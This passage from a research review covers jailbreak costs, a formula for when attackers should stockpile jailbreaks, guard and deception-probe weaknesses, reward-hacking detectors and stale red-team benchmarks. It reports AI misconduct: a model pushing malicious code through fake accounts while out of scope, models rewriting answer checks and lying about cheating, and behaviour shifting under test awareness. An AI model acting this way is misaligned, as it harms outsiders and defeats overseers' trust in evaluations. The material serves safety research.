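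Zhu and colleagues ran this program against the guard classifiers that Anthropic uses in its products, and one run yielded 135 working variants. Disguises can make a model's answers worse, but here the most capable configuration, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort, lost only 2% of its accuracy. The added text misleads the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the chatbot can ignore it. Models are also getting better at working through disguises, so attackers lose less answer quality by using them.

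### Whether more effort keeps paying

If extra effort soon stopped producing new successes, tests with modest budgets would be nearly as informative as tests with large ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found something like this with an attack that grows a tree of rewordings. Of its 477 successes on Claude Fable 5, 247 came at the first step and few came after the third. The most effective attack on the newer Fable 5.1 didn't revise its prompts.

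The success rate of Google DeepMind's swarm of attackers did not level off in this way. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the swarm broke 13 scenarios with the first 150 queries and another 21 with the remaining 170. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, its success rate rose from 66% to 90% over the same range. The studies differ in their goals and targets, but the difference in attackers may explain much of the contrast. A program that keeps rewording the same idea soon runs out of useful variations, while agents that share what they have learned can keep finding new approaches. In a cheap test with a simple attacker, the success rate can therefore level off early and still be far from the true limit.

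Ordinary safeguards reduce the risk. In their main experiments, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that normally surround deployed Gemini models. They also ran a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with all of Google's usual defences active on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a weaker attacker and a limit of 25 queries. Their attack succeeded in 6 scenarios, and an existing public attack program succeeded in 2. The same target had failed in more than 80% of the main scenarios. Because several conditions changed at once, the whole drop can't be attributed to the protections.

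On this evidence, the reply about cost is right about casual misuse. Someone with a few hundred dollars and a ready-made toolkit could have broken some leading models in July 2026 but would probably have failed with others. The reply is much less reassuring about a well-funded group, which could easily afford seven hours of expert work and reuse the resulting attacks. A developer that spends money making known attacks more expensive also learns little about what unknown ones would cost.

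### Attackers who wait

A group with a valuable jailbreak has a reason to save it, because each use gives the developer a chance to notice and block it, and next year's model may be able to do far more harmful work. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an online essay, offers a simple model of this choice.

Suppose the attacker waits Δ months. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months, because the developer may improve its safeguards, someone else may report the same jailbreak, or it may fail on newer models. Meanwhile the capability of models doubles every τ months. The model assumes that each doubling adds one unit to the value of a working jailbreak, so an attack worth $100 today is worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting, relative to using the jailbreak now, is the chance that it still works multiplied by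 what it would then be worth:

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

To find the best delay, differentiate with respect to Δ:

dU/dΔ = 2^(−Δ/h) × [1/τ − (ln 2 / h) × (1 + Δ/τ)]

The first factor is always positive, so the expected value peaks where the bracket equals zero. That happens when 1 + Δ/τ = h / (τ ln 2), which gives:

best Δ = h / ln 2 − τ

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, the evaluation group METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete. The table applies the formula to several half-lives.

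| Half-life h | Best delay | Chance the jailbreak still works | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

If the jailbreak's half-life is a year, the attacker should wait about 13 months, even though the jailbreak will probably have stopped working by then. If the half-life is below τ ln 2, or about 3 months, the attacker gains nothing by waiting. The best delay depends less on the pace of progress than on the half-life. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity task models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its earlier estimate was 8 months. With a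 one-year half-life, the best delay is 12.6 months under the newer estimate and 9.3 months under the earlier one.

Nobody has measured h for jailbreaks. The essay mentions that undisclosed flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of about five years, but a developer can retrain a chatbot or its classifiers far more often than companies rewrite old software. Some jailbreaks may not last nearly as long. In the Gemma experiments, perhaps 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4. If about a year separates two generations, that survival rate implies a half-life of about three months, which is right at the point where an attacker stops gaining by waiting. But a search program had fitted those attacks closely to one model. An attacker who wanted to keep a jailbreak would choose one that worked on several models, and in the public injection competition, attacks that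 beat the most robust agents often worked on others too.

The assumption about value matters just as much. If a jailbreak's value doubled with each doubling of capability, instead of rising by one unit, the expected value would be:

U(Δ) = 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h)

Whenever h is longer than τ, this grows without limit, and the attacker should wait forever. That result is absurd, and it shows that the 13-month answer depends on the choice of growth curve. Impatience shortens the best delay. If an attacker values a gain half as much for every year it is delayed, a one-year half-life has the same effect as a six-month one, and the best delay falls from 13 months to 4.4. In the model, the attacker also uses the jailbreak only once, whereas a careful group could use it sparingly for years.

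There is no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are, and says that other capable groups may not have started attacking models because the models aren't useful enough to them yet. Google's account of an attacker who kept using a cover story once it had worked is some evidence that attackers use jailbreaks immediately instead of saving them, but it applies only to people who were already attacking.

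If attackers hold jailbreaks back, those jailbreaks will be missing from every source developers collect from, including forums, competitions and their own logs. They would also tend to appear together, soon after the release of a model worth attacking. Piet and colleagues found that a detector that retrains on its own labels copes with gradual change, but these attacks would arrive all at once, with no intermediate versions for it to learn from.

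## Classifiers for deception and other misconduct by the model itself

A misconduct classifier detects bad behaviour by the model itself, such as lying to a user or faking a test result. Developers train it on labelled examples, as they do a guard, but the labels are much harder to get right. Most people can recognise a request for help with a weapon, whereas the same false statement can be a lie, a mistake or a line spoken in character.

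### Where the examples come from

The simplest way to collect lies from a model is to tell it to answer some questions truthfully and others falsely, and save both sets of answers. To get lies that are less obviously the result of instructions, researchers write scenarios that give the model a reason to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one that several studies have used. The model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, and if it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

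Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave and call them model organisms, by analogy with laboratory animals. One such model gives wrong answers to any user named Alice.

A third source is recorded reward hacking, in which a model scores well by cheating instead of doing the task. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that replaces the function that checks its answer with one that always reports a pass. In some of these records researchers had prompted the model to cheat, and in others it cheated without prompting.

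A text detector is usually a language model that reads the record and estimates the probability of misconduct. A probe reads the model's activations, as in the detection of harmful prompts. *Did you lie?* (Cooney et al., 2026) adds a follow-up question, "did you lie in the last message?", and trains a probe on the activations at the token where the model answers yes or no. The model may lie again in its answer, but the probe scores the activations, not the answer. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), a later study of probes, the answers in that probe's training data were about which country a famous city is in. The prompts told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie.

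### Lies, reflexes and role-play

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to test a detector for strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Most of the available examples have a simpler explanation.

Some deceptive behaviour may be reflexive. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any idea of what they think, and the model that gives Alice wrong answers is probably doing something similar, as a trained response. To test this, a researcher would have to change the information the model has about Alice and see whether its behaviour changes.

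Other examples may be role-play. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret agent guarding documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the reply as fiction, describing the agent's posture and facial expression. MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. When the researchers asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly found them unconvincing. When asked who wrote the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher.

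A prompt can also change what the model believes. Researchers often ask a model a question in one context to find out what it believes, then count any contrary statement in another context as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case Gemini wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

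Even a deliberately wrong answer may not be an attempt to deceive. In an experiment with Gemma 3 27B, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user probably would not have added that explanation.

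Weaker models make good examples even scarcer. The most sophisticated deception that Smith and colleagues knew of in 2025 depended on written reasoning, because models could do little complex planning without it. A lie is easy to label when the model writes that it intends to mislead the user. But if developers rely on such statements, every example labeled deceptive will contain one, and lies without one will be labeled honest. A detector trained on these labels can do well by spotting talk of deception, and it may miss a later model that can plan a lie without writing anything down.

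Smith and colleagues say that nobody can tell whether detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones without some clear examples of strategic deception. They add that a developer would need such evidence before pausing a model's release because a detector had gone off.

### Liars' Bench

Researchers can avoid the question of intent by detecting any statement that the model believes to be false. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) takes this approach. It is a collection of lies told by open-weight models, and it varies the model's reason for lying and the subject of the lie. Smith and colleagues regard such statements as a useful target for detection but point out that researchers still have to work out what the model believes.

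In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested their own probes on four parts of the collection, using Mistral Small 3.1. They trained the probes on separate data and read the activations either a fifth or two thirds of the way through the model's layers. The table gives the AUC of their standard linear probe. For the last column, they trained a new probe on half of each part and tested it on the other half.

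| What the model lies about | Probe at one fifth | Probe at two thirds | Trained on the same part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI, after an instruction to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

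The probe did well only where the prompt told the model to deceive. The AUC of 0.13 in the bottom row means the probe rated the honest reply as more deceptive in 87% of comparisons. Reversing its scores would improve that result but make the one in the first row much worse. Five other kinds of probe, including one that could combine features in more complex ways, did no better on average.

The last column suggests that the model's activations contain the missing information. The comparison isn't exact, because the probes in that column read the model's response to a follow-up question about deception, but a follow-up probe trained on other data also did badly. A developer with examples of the right kind of lie could apparently detect more such lies, but would first have to know which kind to collect.

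Some of the objections above apply to the labels themselves. Smith and colleagues based their Qwen experiment on the setting in the first row, and their Gemma example came from an early version of the setting in the third row. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made that setting less heavy-handed.

### What the probes had learned

Deception probes can learn shortcuts just as guards do. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The resulting dataset has 8,916 human-reviewed answers. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested did badly, particularly when the true and false answers followed the same character prompt. Several of these probes had been trained on data in which the prompt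 alone was enough to predict the label.

The researchers then built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must add two numbers and put the answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer has square brackets. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the correct answer. Another test makes the false answer more probable as text, and the third makes it match a character's private belief. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

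A new probe passed all three and was also the best at separating true from false answers under role-play. It was a simple linear probe like the others, but its training data included answers that conflicted with instructions. This is good evidence that better-chosen training examples can make a detector generalize, at least for plain factual statements.

The study defines a lie as anything that contradicts what the model says in its default role as an assistant, so claims it makes while playing a flat-earther count as lies. Smith and colleagues doubt that such role-play is deception at all. The broad definition makes sense for protecting users, since a false claim about medicine does the same harm whatever the reason for it. It works much less well for a developer looking for a model with hidden goals, because the classifier would flag every fictional character.

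Different purposes may therefore need different detectors. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single one raised AUC by only 0.032 over a baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. Still, tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance can often get some of the benefit.

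### Cheating is easier to label

Reward hacking usually leaves evidence outside the model, such as an altered test file, so researchers don't always need to know what the model believed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tasks with built-in opportunities to cheat, and a program can check whether the model took one. *hacktrace* (2026) labels each solution by what it does, using hidden tests and a judge. An earlier study had labelled solutions by whether a cheating model or a control model wrote them, which would count a cheating model's honest work as cheating.

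When a program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the model that wrote it may have cheated or just written a bad program. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) criticises earlier work for counting both as reward hacking, although deliberate exploits were rare. It also cites Li and colleagues, who found that monitors trained on cheating prompted by researchers often miss cheating that arises during reinforcement learning.

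Quan and colleagues converted eleven public datasets of reward hacking to one format and ran their main tests on six of them. Language models with no special training did well, and the best reached an AUC of 0.962. But on two datasets of long records of agents using tools, the four strongest models that could be compared were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate, and the share of cheating they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. The cause is unclear because the datasets differ in many ways besides length, but these records are the closest to what current agents do. The researchers also left out records longer than 32,000 tokens.

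To see whether training on recorded cheating would help, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the six datasets at a time and tested it on the remaining one.

| Dataset held out | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Jozdien (code and literary questions) | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| MALT (agent records) | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Countdown (arithmetic game) | 0.969 | 0.999 |
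| TRACE (coding-agent records) | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Matonski (shortcuts on coding prompts) | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| School of Reward Hacks (short tasks) | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| **Average** | **0.859** | **0.895** |

Five of the six results improved, so old examples of cheating can help with unfamiliar ones. However, the average gain came entirely from one dataset, Jozdien, and without it the average change is slightly below zero. Training also made the detector much more confident in some of its mistakes. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a stronger model given only an instruction, averaged 0.943 on the same six datasets. A developer who can afford to run a stronger model may gain more from it than from training a small one on past cases.

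How well a detector transfers also depends on how similar the kinds of cheating are. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), detectors transferred well between flattering the user and padding answers, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these and cheating on code.

### Watching a different or stronger model

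A detector that catches most misconduct by one model may catch less by another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for cheating on a coding benchmark without showing it the models' reasoning. Haiku caught 86% of the cheating by gpt-oss-20b but only 61% of the cheating by models with extra training in character and values. On a second benchmark, the monitors caught both groups about equally often on the 70 tasks where every model had cheated, so most of the overall gap came from differences in which tasks each model cheated on.

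Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on models of different strengths, and all four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, possibly because stronger models represent the difference between truth and falsehood more clearly. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a probe fitted to a weak model would work on a strong one, because developers normally fit activation probes to each model separately.

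*Telling FIBS* gives more direct evidence for reusing old examples. Its training set has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and most of the text came from models other than the one being observed. The researchers tested the resulting probe on models trained to hide a goal. In three of four comparisons, its AUC was 0.91 to 0.95, while Cooney and colleagues' probe had scored about 0.74 to 0.83. In the fourth, it did slightly worse, at 0.70 against about 0.74. The two studies used partly different questions, and a model trained to hide a goal may not resemble one that comes to do so on its own. Still, the examples of other models' misconduct were clearly useful here, perhaps because they were so numerous and varied.

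### Training against recorded misconduct

Developers can also use these records to train the misconduct out of a model. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models not to use strategic deception to evade developers' tests and controls, a behavior known as scheming. Smith and colleagues cite that study as evidence that modern training doesn't eliminate scheming.

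Training against one kind of misconduct can reduce another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, a method trained only on flattery lowered the rate of cheating on code from 61.3% to 48.2%. But in the same paper, rewarding a model for cheating on code raised its rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%.

Results like these are harder to trust when the model can recognise a test. Training on staged misconduct rewards good behaviour in staged scenarios, so the model may learn to behave well everywhere or only when a situation looks staged. Its test score would be the same either way. Scenarios are easier to recognise if developers have published them. The UK AI Security Institute found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

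### A replayed incident

In July 2026 the institute gave another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, but the model also had real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. It described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise.

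Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the case for the institute with simulated tools. They took a summary of the model's work up to the attack and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

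This is a real case of the labelling problem. If the answer to the direct question shows what Mythos 5 believed, the model did not believe its claim that the maintainer was simulated. If its beliefs changed with the context, as Gemini's seemed to, the claim was a bad mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer a third description, motivated reasoning, because the model's invalid arguments always favoured the conclusion that let it continue. Such reasoning can also mislead a text detector. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the reasoning made it look acceptable.

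The researchers then built 100 similar scenarios and ran eight models through them several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
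| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. They also much more often raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

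Simple arithmetic shows what the scores leave open. Let a be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test:

observed attack rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

The first term can't be negative, so:

rate when it does not recognise the test ≤ observed attack rate / (1 − a)

Mythos 5.1 attacked in about one run out of 300. If it recognised the test in 90% of runs, its attack rate in the rest was at most about 3%. If it recognised the test in 99%, that rate could have been as high as 33%. Test awareness could explain the entire fall from 60% only if the model recognised the test in more than 99% of runs. That is a demanding condition, so some of the improvement is probably real. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so its written reasoning gives only a minimum for the share of runs in which it recognised the test.

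Even a real improvement wouldn't show that the newer models had learned from this incident. Järviniemi and colleagues had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained them, and other changes could have had the same effect. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose instead, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32% for its successors. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so its 0% rate may partly reflect inability.

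Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured rate. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while insisting that he was simulated.

### Real incidents as examples

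Despite these difficulties, an incident like this one is a better example than an invented scene with a secret agent. The model acted rather than just talked, and Smith and colleagues consider actions stronger evidence of belief than statements, though they warn that behaviour outside the laboratory can be just as hard to label. The record also includes the long series of failed attempts before the attack, which someone writing a staged scenario might not have thought to include. The institute produced 225 replays per model from this one record and based the 100 new scenarios on it.

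Examples of milder misconduct are no longer scarce. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models in another of the institute's studies cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Developers in 2025 had far fewer spontaneous examples of a capable model cheating and then denying it.

Serious incidents remain rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. A first filter left 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude examined more closely. It found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. All four took place in exercises built by the same outside company, so a classifier trained on them might mostly learn to recognize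 that company's exercises. A classifier would also need a very low false positive rate to be useful for finding the next incident, since even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 9,200 false alarms on those 9.2 million transcripts.

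## How red-team test sets go out of date

Developers also keep old failures as tests, and a stored test can lose its value even if its text never changes. This can happen in four ways, which affect the score differently.

| What changes | Effect on a test of refusals | Does the model look safer than it is? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains the model on the test's prompts | The model usually refuses more of them | Usually |
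| A developer blocks the stored attacks | Fewer of them succeed | Yes, if other attacks still work |
| Real misuse no longer resembles the prompts | The score can stay high | Yes, for disguised misuse |
| New threats or new kinds of system appear | None, because the test leaves them out | Yes, for whatever is missing |

When a developer blocks an attack stored in the test set, the better score reflects a real improvement against that attack, but it doesn't show resistance to attacks in general.

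Training on the test has the opposite effect when the test measures a dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software. A model that has memorised the answers scores higher and so looks more dangerous than it is.

### Training on the test

Once a dataset is public, copies of it spread, and a developer may train on them without meaning to. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders usually look for contamination by comparing scores on public and unseen prompts. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one detector got a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. But the detector was built to spot prompt injections, and JailbreakBench's plain harmful requests may fall outside that task. The large drops in performance that Young found when guard models were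 tested on new prompts were similarly ambiguous.

A more direct check is to put a canary, a unique random string, in the dataset before releasing it. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on the file. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, recommend wider use of canaries. But a canary can't reveal training on copies that leave the string out. Abdelnabi and colleagues also suspect that a model can benefit from learning a benchmark's format even if it has never seen the questions, which would make contamination even harder to rule out.

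### A published scenario that newer models failed

Contamination may have made models look less safe on a test of misconduct in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a small study that the research group Aithos posted online. Normally, contamination should make a model look safer on such a test. The study used an insider-trading scenario that has been public since November 2023 and that deception researchers often borrow. The researchers wrote 200 new versions with the same meaning, 50 at each of four lengths: much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. They ran the original and each new version 100 times per model and recorded how often the model made the illegal trade.

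Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs with the published text, but almost never in the much shorter versions and rarely in the much longer ones. Llama 3.3 also behaved well in the much shorter versions, but it made the trade in more than 85% of runs with the published text. Claude Sonnet 4 did not make the trade in any version.

Aithos suggests that training on the published scenario gave Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 a narrow blind spot. One possible cause is imitation, since published accounts describe GPT-4 making the trade and hiding the reason, and a model trained on them might continue the story the same way.

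Other results in the study make this explanation less convincing. Qwen 3 failed about as often on rewordings of similar length as on the original, and Llama 3.3 often failed on rewordings of similar or greater length. Claude Haiku 3 also did worst near the published wording, although its training data should have ended before the scenario came out. Researchers tend to publish wordings that produce misconduct, so this one may have been unusually effective from the start.

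The models may also just be sensitive to wording. An earlier paper from the same group, *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), reported that small changes to the scenario's phrasing or formatting moved three models from never making the trade to making it 70% to 88% of the time. The cause remains unknown, but a developer could test the contamination theory by training two copies of a model, one with the published material and one without it. Whatever the cause, a score from one famous prompt is a poor estimate of how a model behaves in that situation.

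### Patched attacks and scores near the ceiling

Patching lowers the success rate of stored attacks until the test can hardly distinguish one model from the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports this problem with the company's standard test of disallowed requests, on which its recent models scored almost perfectly. OpenAI planned to stop publishing the results because they no longer gave a useful signal.

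Its test of known jailbreaks was close to the same point. On requests about non-violent crime, GPT-5's reasoning model gave a safe reply 99.5% of the time and the older o3 98.5% of the time. The scores look nearly identical, but if they are accurate, o3 failed three times as often. The number of prompts needed to detect such a difference reliably is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

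Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and the constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For failure rates of 0.5% and 1.5%, n is about 1,550 prompts per model. A harder set would need far fewer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 25 prompts per model would be enough to detect a gap that large.

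That gap could reflect a general improvement or training on jailbreaks like those in the test. The two percentages aren't enough to tell which, so it helps to know how the test relates to the training data. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI amended it to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training. A model can't have trained on a test built after its training, though it may have trained on something similar.

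OpenAI replaced its saturated test with conversations based on difficult examples from real use. According to its account of GPT-5.5 Instant, it built these tests around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. This makes the tests harder, but it also favours new models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of all prompts. Each model always fails on the same prompts, but the two models' failures are unrelated. If the developer keeps only the prompts that the old model fails, the old model's failure rate on the test is 100% and the new model's is 10%, although neither is safer. Successive models from one company probably share many weaknesses, so the real bias would be smaller.

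A ceiling causes a different problem on tests of dangerous skills. A saturated test can show that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far beyond it the model has gone. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training could run an influence campaign. The model's score fell in the range Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds, and the company noted that the test appeared saturated.

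### Trigger words in AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench and HarmBench, both released before 2025, remain two of the most widely used collections of harmful requests. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that both datasets rely heavily on words and phrases that make the harm obvious. Many requests name a crime outright or add that the user wants to avoid getting caught. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers seldom write this way because it would trigger a refusal.

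The datasets also repeat themselves. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near copy elsewhere in the set. After removing duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, Golchin and Wetter had 207 left. If models treat near copies alike, a score from AdvBench is about as precise as one from 207 separate requests. Its margin of error is then larger than the full count suggests by a factor of:

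√(520 / 207) ≈ 1.6

The researchers next had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request to keep the harmful aim but remove the language that made it obvious. They tested the original and rewritten requests on ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7. An original request counted as a successful attack if a judge model, also GPT-5.1, rated the reply unsafe. For a rewritten request, the reply also had to be practical. The average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench.

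The models' ranking also changed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked safest on the original HarmBench, where only 0.5% of requests succeeded against each. On the rewritten requests, they had the two highest success rates, 89% and 83%. With 200 requests, some of the differences among the rewritten scores could be due to chance, but the original scores did not predict how often the rewritten requests would succeed against these two models.

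Golchin and Wetter conclude that trigger words cause most of the refusals. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the rewriting also moved many requests into a fictional setting, such as a game. Fiction has been a common disguise since the first ChatGPT jailbreaks and might explain much of the rise by itself. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one set of rewrites that changes only the wording and another that changes only the setting.

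They also didn't compare the datasets with records of real misuse. Other work offers some support for their view. Jiang and colleagues' harmful prompts from real conversations combined far more jailbreak tactics than the older crowdworker attacks. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which detectors trained on existing datasets did badly on real users' chatbot queries. Some people do ask for harmful help bluntly, so AdvBench can still measure how a model responds to careless misuse, but it gives little information about how the model responds to people who hide what they want. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used difficult requests from real use and from human red-teaming, which should reduce this problem.

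### Threats missing from the test

A test can't detect a kind of failure that nobody thought to include. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) shows how quickly such gaps can appear. It updates a 2024 test that covered 314 kinds of risk taken from government and company policies. Naphade and colleagues wrote a program that reads new government rules, compares each one with the existing categories and proposes new categories for people to review. It found 21, including theft of a model's parameters, autonomous cyberattacks and the use of synthetic media to manipulate elections.

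A model could fail completely in all 21 without losing anything on the 2024 test. Even the updated average could partly hide the problem. A model that scored 0.90 on the old categories and zero on the new ones would have an overall score of:

0.90 × 314 / 335 ≈ 0.84

A developer therefore has to look at the new categories separately. The update also depends on regulators, so it will miss threats that no government has written about yet.

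Security tests age especially fast because companies keep patching the software they describe. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that researchers used some early network intrusion datasets for more than a decade, although the data was obsolete within two years. They expect the same of current benchmarks such as CyberGym, which has 1,507 software flaws, and Cybench, which has 40 hacking challenges.

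The paper describes an imaginary benchmark from 2024. By 2026, developers have fixed most of the flaws it tests for and published explanations, which newer models read during training, so scores rise without any gain in skill. Meanwhile, attackers have moved to kinds of flaw that the benchmark doesn't include, and being good at finding those doesn't raise a model's score. The first effect makes models look more dangerous than they are, and the second can make them look less dangerous, so the overall error could go in either direction. The paper illustrates its argument with examples but doesn't measure the size of either effect.

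### Jailbreak Distillation

One way to keep a test difficult is to rebuild it from new attacks. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) automates this in four steps.

1. They took the 200 harmful requests in HarmBench and ran existing attack programs against four small development models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. This produced a large pool of jailbreaks.
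2. They tried every jailbreak in the pool on all four models and ranked it by how many it beat.
3. They kept the top 500 as the test, choosing at random among ties.
4. They ran those 500 prompts, unchanged, on models that had played no part in building the test.

When new models or attack programs come out, a developer can add them and run the process again. The test takes less computing power than running new attacks on every model, and every model is tested on the same prompts.

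Zhang and colleagues judged the result partly by its effectiveness, the attack success rate averaged over ten held-out models. They also measured separability, the share of the 45 possible model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

| Test set | Effectiveness | Pairs separated | HarmBench requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 18.4% | 34 of 45 | 100% |
| WildJailbreak | 63.2% | 39 of 45 | Not built from HarmBench |
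| 500 jailbreaks picked at random from the pool | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
| 500 jailbreaks that beat the most development models | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |
| Best jailbreaks for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |

Choosing prompts that worked broadly made the test set nearly 29 points more effective than choosing at random. But the most effective set distinguished fewer pairs of models than the plain requests, because most of its prompts worked against most of the models. It also left out 45 of the 200 harmful requests. Choosing the best prompts for each request separately was somewhat less effective but avoided most of these losses.

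### Can weak models choose a test for strong ones?

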